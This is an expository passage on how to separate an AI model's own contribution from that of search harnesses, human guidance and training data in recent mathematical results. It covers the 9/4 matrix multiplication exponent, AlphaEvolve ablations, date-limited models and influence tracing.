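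The new approach started from polynomials. Multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients takes *ab* products by the definition. Evaluating both polynomials at *a* + *b* − 1 points, multiplying the values, and reconstructing the answer from them takes only *a* + *b* − 1 products. If one polynomial is a constant, this is the same as multiplying a number by a list of numbers, which is the simplest kind of matrix multiplication. Such pieces can be combined into larger matrix products.

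OpenAI's proof did not construct an algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, extended one of its steps and built an explicit algorithm from it. The main trick is to get several polynomial products from fewer multiplications. Suppose that the task is to multiply a polynomial A, in the variable z, by each of the polynomials P₁, P₂ and so on up to P₍c₊₁₎:

1. Form the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, and multiply each by A.
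2. Shift the results by multiplying the second by z, the third by z², and so on. Then add them all. The terms in the middle cancel, which leaves AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c₊₁₎.
3. If c is large enough, these two terms do not overlap, so the first coefficients of the sum are those of AP₁. The differences then give AP₂, AP₃ and the rest in turn.
4. This yields c + 1 products from c multiplications, but each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the saving. The gain comes from a gap of zeros between the two remaining terms. There is enough room in it for part of another product.

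The procedure therefore gives c + 2 results, one of them partial, from c multiplications. Repeating it with more variables multiplies the gain. Pass shows that the exponent can then come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10, the exponent is about 2.367, which already beats the August record. With c = 100, it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The algorithm is useless in practice because the constant factors that the exponent leaves out are enormous.

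Other researchers quickly worked through the proof. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it and gives an explicit algorithm. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the argument and extends it from the complex numbers to every field (every number system with the usual four operations). *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) also extends the argument to every field, and proves that no combination of the ingredients in OpenAI's proof can give an upper bound below 9/4.

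That left open whether different ingredients could do better. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that none can, so ω is exactly 9/4. OpenAI supposes that a faster algorithm exists and shows how to use it repeatedly to shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than another of OpenAI's theorems allows. OpenAI has also formalised the value of ω in Lean.

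*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the geometric picture that the number 9/4 comes from. The two input matrices and the answer sit at the three tips of a tripod with arms of length 1. Each pair shares an index, such as the row number that the first matrix shares with the answer. Each shared index is given a value equal to the distance between its two tips, which is 2, so the three values total 6. A bit of information shared by all three tips is given the value 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

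The proof's lower bound for n×n matrices is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4×4 matrices that is only 12 after rounding up, so the proof does not rule out a method with 47 products.

### How new the ideas were

The upper bound of 9/4 was not in the literature for a model to copy, though its proof relies mostly on known techniques. Interpolating polynomials is an old technique, and the theory that OpenAI used to compare algebraic problems dates from Strassen's work in the 1980s. Xie still graded the argument as new for a bound on ω because a literature search had found no earlier work that combined these tools in the same way. The argument's central step keeps many pieces of a computation that earlier methods had to discard.

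Xie also identified a 2026 paper by Josh Alman and Baitian Li as a template that OpenAI had not cited. That paper used a similar kind of argument for narrower bounds. The similarity weakens any claim that the model invented the whole approach, but knowing the template would not have made 9/4 obvious. Alman also co-wrote the August paper, which improved the old limit only in its fourth decimal place.

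### Minimum spanning trees

Another advance came in November, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem. Given a set of towns and the cost of each possible link between them, the task is to choose the links that connect every town at the lowest total cost.

The algorithm runs in linear time, so its number of steps is at most proportional to the size of the network. No algorithm can be fundamentally faster, since every algorithm must read every cost. Researchers had known since the 1990s how to reach linear time with an algorithm that makes random choices, but whether a deterministic algorithm could do the same had remained open for decades.

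The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three authors in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the work.

This is better evidence of the model's contribution than a company's announcement would be, because researchers usually gain from emphasising their own ideas. But it only establishes who supplied the ideas, not how close they were to earlier work on spanning trees or how often the model fails on comparable problems.

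### Where the harness matters most

The objection that the harness deserves the credit is strongest for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, because people chose the problems and wrote the scoring functions, and the search loop discarded bad suggestions. In the 4×4 case, the models' code also relied on a numerical optimiser to produce the final answer. Measuring how much the language models added requires ablations and comparisons with simpler search methods, which the next section covers.

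The same objection is weaker against the proof that ω is 9/4. The model had to produce an argument that covers every possible algorithm, because scoring proposed algorithms in a search loop cannot rule out a faster one.

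## Separating the model's share from the system's

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs, a scoring program rejects most of them, and a search loop puts the best ones into the next prompt. If such a system finds something that was missing from the training data, which part supplied it?

Credit for a result usually can't be split into percentages between the model and the rest of the system. If neither the model nor the loop finds anything without the other, dividing the credit is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. But researchers can replace one part and measure what changes, and they can examine which part produced the missing step.

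### The arguments for the system and for the model

The argument for crediting the system is that selection can turn weak guesses into a discovery. FunSearch kept only the best of millions of samples, and people had chosen the problem, the program skeleton and the scoring function. On this view, the model only supplied variation, and another source of variation could have replaced it.

The argument for crediting the model is that random changes to a program almost never improve it. A line of 20 characters chosen at random from a set of 100 has a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of matching one particular line. Even if a trillion lines would work, a million random attempts would almost certainly all fail. A loop that succeeds within a million samples must be getting them from a source that already favours useful code.

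Random typing is a weak baseline, though. Older evolutionary systems change code using handwritten rules. Novikov and colleagues argue that such rules are hard to design and may miss important properties of the subject, whereas a language model can use its general knowledge. A fair test would run the same loop with handwritten rules in place of the model.

### What repetition can amplify

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the verifier never makes a mistake. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

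| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repetition can make a rare success almost certain, but it can't help if the model would never propose the answer.

A search loop can do better than repetition by keeping partial progress. Suppose a program needs three successive changes, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of making the next one on each attempt. The chance of making all three in one attempt is 1 in a million, so it takes a million attempts on average. A loop that keeps each change needs about 300. This only works if the scoring function rewards each change separately.

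A circle-packing problem from the AlphaEvolve paper shows how a loop can get stuck. The task is to fit 26 circles into a 1-by-1 square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached about 2.636. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes two kinds of program that a model wrote for this task. One kind places circles of a fixed radius in rows, and never got above about 89% of the best known total. The other starts from the same rows but adjusts the positions and radii with an optimiser from SciPy, a free scientific computing library, and came close to the record.

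In one run, the model spent hundreds of attempts improving a program of the first kind, and its best total in generation 437 was only 2.167. The loop could select better rows, but it could not call the optimiser until the model proposed doing so. The model did propose it in other runs, so the chance of a proposal was not zero. The attempts in a loop are not independent, because each prompt contains earlier programs, which may make the model less likely to try a different approach.

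### When the verifier makes mistakes

Now suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. A thousand attempts will produce, on average, one correct answer and about 50 wrong answers that pass. Only about 2% of the accepted answers are correct, and more attempts do not change that proportion. Making the accepted answers reliable requires a better verifier or a better model.

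Checking each answer twice would cut the 5% to 0.25% only if the two checks made independent mistakes, and two checks by the same model may well miss the same error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports a test on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, in which each method was allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of the correct proofs. A vote among 16 checks by a deliberately weak model caught 36% of the wrong proofs. OSVerify, a harness in which one agent points out possible errors and another decides whether they are real, caught 58% with the same model.

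This trouble doesn't arise when a program counts the points in a cap set, or when Lean checks a proof of a correctly stated problem. Search loops are therefore much more useful for problems whose solutions can be checked exactly.

### What the ablations removed

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations of AlphaEvolve on two tasks, finding ways to multiply matrices and fitting balls around a central ball. Giving the model the same initial program every time, instead of its best earlier programs, made the results worse on both tasks. So did removing problem-specific context, such as instructions and equations, from the prompt. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when they used only a small language model or when they let the model rewrite only one part of the program.

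These results are evidence that the loop, the model and the information people put into the prompt all contributed. They don't show how much a language model adds over random or handwritten changes, because none of the ablations replaced the models with either. The researchers repeated each setting only three times and published curves rather than exact scores.

FunSearch's model may have contributed less, since larger models did not improve the results. If extra knowledge in the model made no difference, much of the success probably came from generating many samples and selecting among them. Even so, the model wrote the rule that picked out the 512 points of the cap set.

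### Simpler ways of using the same model

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether an elaborate loop is necessary. They ran each method on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve was not publicly available, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's results came out.

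One simple method, repeated sampling, prompts the model many times to write a program from scratch and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and prompts it for another batch. It uses the scores only at the end, so it tests whether the loop needs to favour better programs. The table gives five of the nine results, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

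| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Squared ratio of longest to shortest distance among 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Smallest triangle formed by a set of points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
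| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and repeated sampling did so on four. The difference between the methods is uncertain because the researchers could run ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. But ShinkaEvolve's more complicated selection did not give it a clear advantage.

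The simple methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve's 593 balls. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert information, so the gap doesn't prove that its loop was better. But the gap is consistent with the ablation in which AlphaEvolve did worse on the same problem without its earlier programs. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also objects that the simple methods did worse than evolution on the three kinds of problem it tested, but the alternative it proposes, and reports to be competitive, is another simple method.

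Gideoni and colleagues found that the prompt could matter a lot. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing tells the model to vary the sizes of the circles and suggests SciPy's optimiser, which was missing from the stuck run. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt containing little expert advice. Six runs are too few for a precise comparison, but they support Davis's complaint that outsiders could not tell how much of AlphaEvolve's success was due to expert tuning.

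For the uncertainty inequality, restating the problem had a larger effect than changing the search method. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three of the other methods found the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482.

### Solving the problems without a language model

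In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote some of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems as equations and inequalities and searched for solutions with general-purpose solvers instead of a language model. For circle packing, the inequalities require each circle to stay inside the square and the centres of any two circles to be at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. The solver adjusts the positions and radii to maximise the sum of all the radii.

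| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Solver | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 32 circles in a square | 2.93794 | 2.93957 | Higher |
| Squared distance ratio, 16 points in the plane | 12.88927 | 12.88924 | Lower |
| Squared distance ratio, 14 points in space | 4.16585 | 4.16578 | Lower |

Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells one of the solvers, Xpress. But the free solver SCIP also found the new arrangement of 32 circles, and the researchers checked all their solutions with AlphaEvolve's own verification code. A more important limitation is that they chose problems that are easy to write as equations, so their success is not evidence that solvers would work on problems where nobody knows how to write suitable ones.

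The language models in search loops often come to use the same kind of tool. Berthold and colleagues' follow-up, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026), mentions that an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve ended up calling one of SciPy's optimisers. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took a single program from the middle of a run and tuned its numerical settings with a standard method. On mathematical problems, this often did as well as the whole run or better. The model's early changes to the program's structure were still necessary, but ordinary tuning could replace much of the later search.

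For circle packing, a numerical optimiser calculated the positions and radii that were missing from the training data. The model contributed a program that called the optimiser, which is a familiar technique. AlphaEvolve's 48-product method for multiplying matrices also came from a numerical optimiser, but the models had improved that optimiser considerably.

### Research proofs with and without a harness

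In research mathematics, the model writes the proof, and the harness supplies time, checking and memory. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* compares models with and without three harnesses. In Rethlas, one agent writes a proof and a fresh session checks it, and the process repeats until the checker finds no errors or gaps. In Danus, several agents work on parts of a problem and share the results that pass a check. Pharos is a version of Danus for stronger models. Shurui Liu, who wrote the notes, helped build these systems.

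| Problem | Model in its web interface | Model in a harness |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: proof in 44 minutes |
| A conjecture about matroids | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
| A construction for matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | Danus, mainly with GPT-5.5: solved in about 5 days |
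| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with expert guidance: no solution | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: proof in 20 hours |

These are selected cases with very few runs, and the systems used very different amounts of computing. On the matroid construction, Danus had seven agents working for about 50 hours. They proved 3,157 intermediate results, and the solution needed 499 of them. Danus also consulted 13 times with GPT-5.5 Pro, which had failed on its own. The comparison can't show whether the organisation of the work mattered or whether the same amount of computing would have been enough however it was organised. Rethlas failed on this problem in three runs, so a simple loop of writing and checking was not enough at the scale tried.

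The harnesses did not contain solutions. Rethlas's instructions give general advice, such as trying a simple example or looking for a counterexample. But Rethlas also includes a search engine covering 8.5 million published mathematical statements, so a harness can supply facts the model did not learn in training. The comparisons do not separate this help from the effect of extra time.

### More elaborate harnesses

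A web interface and a research harness differ in many ways. Two larger experiments give a better idea of what an elaborate harness adds to a basic one, although neither tests a model entirely on its own.

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested a basic version of their system on the nine statements about Erdős problems that the full system had settled. In the full system, agents shared partial proofs, which were ranked, and could call AlphaProof. In the basic version, each agent worked separately, revising a Lean proof in response to error messages. With 100 attempts per problem, the basic version solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of the harder problems, but was generally cheaper on the others.

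The researchers included only problems the full system had already solved, which favoured the full system. The basic version's success is therefore strong evidence that the sharing and ranking were not essential. The model was essential, since the basic version solved none of the problems with either of two smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof alone also solved none. The researchers did not remove Lean's error messages, which they believe were an important part of the basic version's success.

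*OEIS Open* tested a basic harness on the 492 number-sequence conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues had used. Claude Opus 4.8, with little more than a command line, a text editor and Lean, resolved 147 of them, or 30%. Google DeepMind's full system had resolved 9%, at a similar cost per success. The newer model may explain some of the difference, because Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model in DeepMind's system.

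*OEIS Open* avoids that problem by making the comparison within a single study, and it found that subagents, persistent memory and a library of papers did not improve accuracy. But the comparison used a random sample of 100 conjectures and could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The models may also have learned much of the papers' content in training.

A tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by only about ten percentage points. If every conjecture had the same chance of being resolved per attempt, the repeated-sampling formula would predict a much steeper rise, such as the one from 9.5% to 63% in the first row of the table above. The conjectures probably vary enormously in difficulty, so extra spending resolves only a few more.

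These results are compatible with Liu's. The basic harness in *OEIS Open* already let a model work for up to 72 hours and check its proofs in Lean, whereas Liu's baseline is a chat window. A model may gain a lot from being able to keep working and check its results, and much less from further additions to the harness.

### How stronger models changed the balance

FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, but later systems did. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) tested several models in the same search system on a problem about placing points in a triangle. The more advanced models consistently had better average results over 60 runs.

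The model can make a large difference on open problems. FrontierMath Erdős (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave every model the same harness, so the harness can't explain why only GPT-6 Astra succeeded. OpenAI says its disproof of the unit distance conjecture used no search harness.

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose their elaborate system because simpler loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They write that models had changed enough by the time they ran the comparison for the basic version to work. They expect the full system's remaining advantage on the hardest problems to shrink as models improve.

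Liu's group also simplified parts of its harness. Danus gave its agents small steps that took about ten minutes each and used a separate model for expert advice. Pharos, built for GPT-6 Astra, drops the separate model and gives its agents harder steps that take one or two hours.

Harnesses are still useful. In the third batch of First Proof, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, although ProofCouncil also used other models. Liu expects stronger models to make detailed instructions unnecessary, but argues that any task too long to fit in a model's context will still need some kind of harness.

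## Experiments that control or search the training data

An ablation can also remove part of the training data. If researchers leave out a subject and the model still reaches results in it, the model did not copy those results. Researchers can also keep the full training data and search it for the documents that contributed to an answer. In most of the cases so far, people relied on a date, a promise of secrecy or a failed search to infer that a task was absent from the training data. In these experiments, researchers remove the material themselves or check the training data for it.

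### Models trained only on old text

The simplest way to exclude later knowledge from a model is to train it only on text from before a fixed date. The Codeforces comparison relied on GPT-4's existing cutoff, but researchers who train their own model can choose the date.

Many models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are built for historical research or forecasting. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models limited to text from before 1918 and lists several others. One of these, ChronoGPT, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so researchers can test forecasts with a version whose training data predates the outcome.

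*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. To look for a skill that a model could not have learned from that text, the researchers gave a series of such models HumanEval, a standard set of short exercises in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. The prompts included some Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each exercise.

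The models solved a few exercises, and the number rose slowly with training compute. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains plenty of Python. Every correct solution was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In one exercise, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus.

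Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But a model that copies an example and varies it slightly could produce the minus sign by chance in 100 attempts. Knowing how many attempts included that change would help. The result is better evidence of in-context learning, since the model produced working code in a language invented 60 years after its training cutoff.

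### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues call models like talkie "contamination-free by construction", but talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. It also had some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The program that filtered its training text had missed some later material.

Later material can get into a collection of old texts when a catalogue misdates a document or a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, also found library stamps and web addresses in their sources. They mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the words "Digitized by Google". According to Levine and colleagues, conventional scanning software makes so many transcription errors that the text is much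 less useful for training, while newer AI transcription tends to insert modern facts.

Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce modern ideas, because developers often use a modern model to help. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version spoke in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. They took every practice answer from an old document and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

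To check for leaks, Luo and colleagues measured how well several models predicted descriptions of 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. The models limited to old text did worse on events after their cutoffs, while the date made little difference for Llama 3.1, a modern model. This is good evidence that most later knowledge is missing from the old-text models, but it can't rule out a leak about one discovery, because a few pages on relativity would hardly change an average over thousands of events.

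### Hassabis's 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder task for a date-limited model. The developer would train it only on what was known in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would consider a model that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

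Much of the necessary material was in print by 1911. Einstein had proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. Mathematicians had worked out how to calculate in curved spaces, and astronomers had measured a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. The model would have to come up with the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations that relate the curvature to matter. A grader could check whether those equations give the unexplained part of Mercury's drift, about 43 arcseconds a century.

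Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with a model called Machina Mirabilis, which was meant to be trained only on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Hla described to the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets of energy. But it did not develop the suggestion, and it mostly imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

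Even the suggestion about pulses is weak evidence of a new idea. Newton had described light as a stream of particles some 200 years earlier, so a model could adapt the idea from old books. The cutoff was also looser than the name "pre-1900" implies. Hla writes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model was trained on some later data, and describes a cleaner version. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* documents a version that Hla used as a foundation for physics reasoning, and says it had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Those texts could have covered packets of energy, which Max Planck introduced in December 1900.

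The failures are weak evidence too, because the model was not very capable. Luo and colleagues tested several date-limited models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla's base model) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
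| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, which lowers the older models' scores. Even so, models that guess at school science questions would not be expected to derive relativity. Levine and colleagues think they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than those that settled famous conjectures in 2026. An earlier cutoff makes the test stricter but leaves less text for training.

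A prompt can also supply part of the discovery. Hla's prompt included the elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein had to recognise for himself that this was the right place to start. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving a model only consistency requirements and the observations available before relativity. It also suggests testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, which would avoid leaks from history books.

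An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues resembles the second proposal, although the hidden law was Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, they gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems and looked for that law in what it had learned. They found a different, incorrect law for each system.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models could not pass Hassabis's test however capable they became. Zahavy divides reasoning into deduction, which derives consequences from premises, induction, which generalises from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. In this view, Einstein needed abduction because he had too little data for induction and because deduction can't supply its own premises. Zahavy accepts that a language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's premises, but considers it structurally incapable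 of proposing the premises.

This is another version of the claim that language models can only recombine what they have learned. The history supports the need for abduction but does not show that a language model can't do it. Mullainathan, in whose own experiment AI did poorly, told Nature that the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture had made a real conceptual advance, introducing small new abstractions as it worked. 张 adds that it still drew on ideas from the literature and made no leap like Einstein's. A clean success on the 1911 test would refute Zahavy's claim.

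### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that would remove much more than recent knowledge. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, describes this "AlphaZero Test", named after the program that taught itself chess without studying human games. A prover would receive the Ramanujan conjecture in its original form, with no outside data or theory, and would have to decide whether it is true.

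The statement needs only school algebra. Multiply out

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

without end, and the result begins x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1,472x⁴ + 4,830x⁵. Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that for every prime p, the number in front of xᵖ is between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2). For p = 5, the limit is about 13,975, and 4,830 is well within it. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974, using a large body of algebraic geometry that mathematicians had developed in the meantime.

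Sarnak predicts that a prover will fail this test and will fail to prove most theorems whose known proofs depend on such theories. He expects provers to extend existing theories instead. Gamburd considers OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof an extension of this kind, since the model could start from everything in the published literature.

The test would require a prover that had learned only from the rules of logic and its own attempts. Disconnecting a current language model from the internet would not be enough, because the model has already learned the theory in training. The test is stricter than Hassabis's, which allows the model everything Einstein could have read, so a pass would be very strong evidence of new ideas. A failure would be less informative, since no human has proved the conjecture without a theory built by others.

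### Tracing an answer to its documents

Researchers can also investigate which documents affected a particular answer after training, rather than removing documents in advance. Ideally, they would delete one document, retrain the model and check whether the answer became less probable. Repeating this for millions of documents is impractical, so they use the finished model to estimate the effect of deleting each one, which is called an influence estimate.

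A model with only two weights can show the idea. Suppose that the change that most efficiently makes a certain answer more probable raises the first weight by 2 units for every 1 unit on the second. Training on document A pushes the weights up by 1 and 1, and training on document B pushes the first up by 1 and the second down by 2. To score each document, multiply matching numbers and add:

- Document A: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3
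- Document B: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0

Document A made the answer more probable, and document B made no difference. For a real model, the calculation covers billions of weights and adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains them.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data of two Cohere models, which have 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

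The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 37% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The answers to intermediate steps rarely appeared in those documents either.

The influential documents for mathematics tended to show a procedure, as a formula, a worked solution or computer code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers, while each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents. The models also relied less on any single document for mathematics than for factual questions.

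This result supports the critics who say that the technique was familiar, because the models had learned their methods from documents that demonstrated them. It counts against the claim that the answers themselves had leaked into the training data. But finding a slope is a single known procedure, so the experiment can't show how a model combines several procedures in a way that nobody has tried.

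### Larger searches and their limits

Ruis and colleagues ranked only a small sample of the pretraining data, so they could have missed an important document. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all the pretraining data, more than 160 billion tokens, of a model with 8 billion weights. Their influence estimates were best at finding passages that affected the model's predictions, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. A passage that states a fact is therefore not necessarily one the model learned it from, though the two methods agreed more closely for larger models.

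Simpler tools look for matching words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its Olmo models, finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training text. It takes seconds, but it misses reworded copies, which the standard filters also missed when Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data. A match may be just a common phrase, and it doesn't prove that the model took the answer from that document.

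Influence estimates are also approximations. They predict how a model would behave if a document had been left out of its training data, but models this large can't be retrained often enough to check many of those predictions. The experiments by Ruis and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues traced only pretraining documents, whereas reasoning models also learn from millions of practice solutions during reinforcement learning. A model could have learned a method at that stage even if it appears in no human document.

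Outsiders can't trace the famous results to particular training documents because the models' developers have not released the training data. OpenAI could try to do this for the unit distance disproof by ranking documents by their influence on the step that lets the number fields grow. If the most influential documents were about error-correcting codes and sphere packings, that would support the view that the model transferred the idea from those subjects. If they included an overlooked note that applied the same construction to points in the plane, that would suggest the model had learned the connection from someone else.
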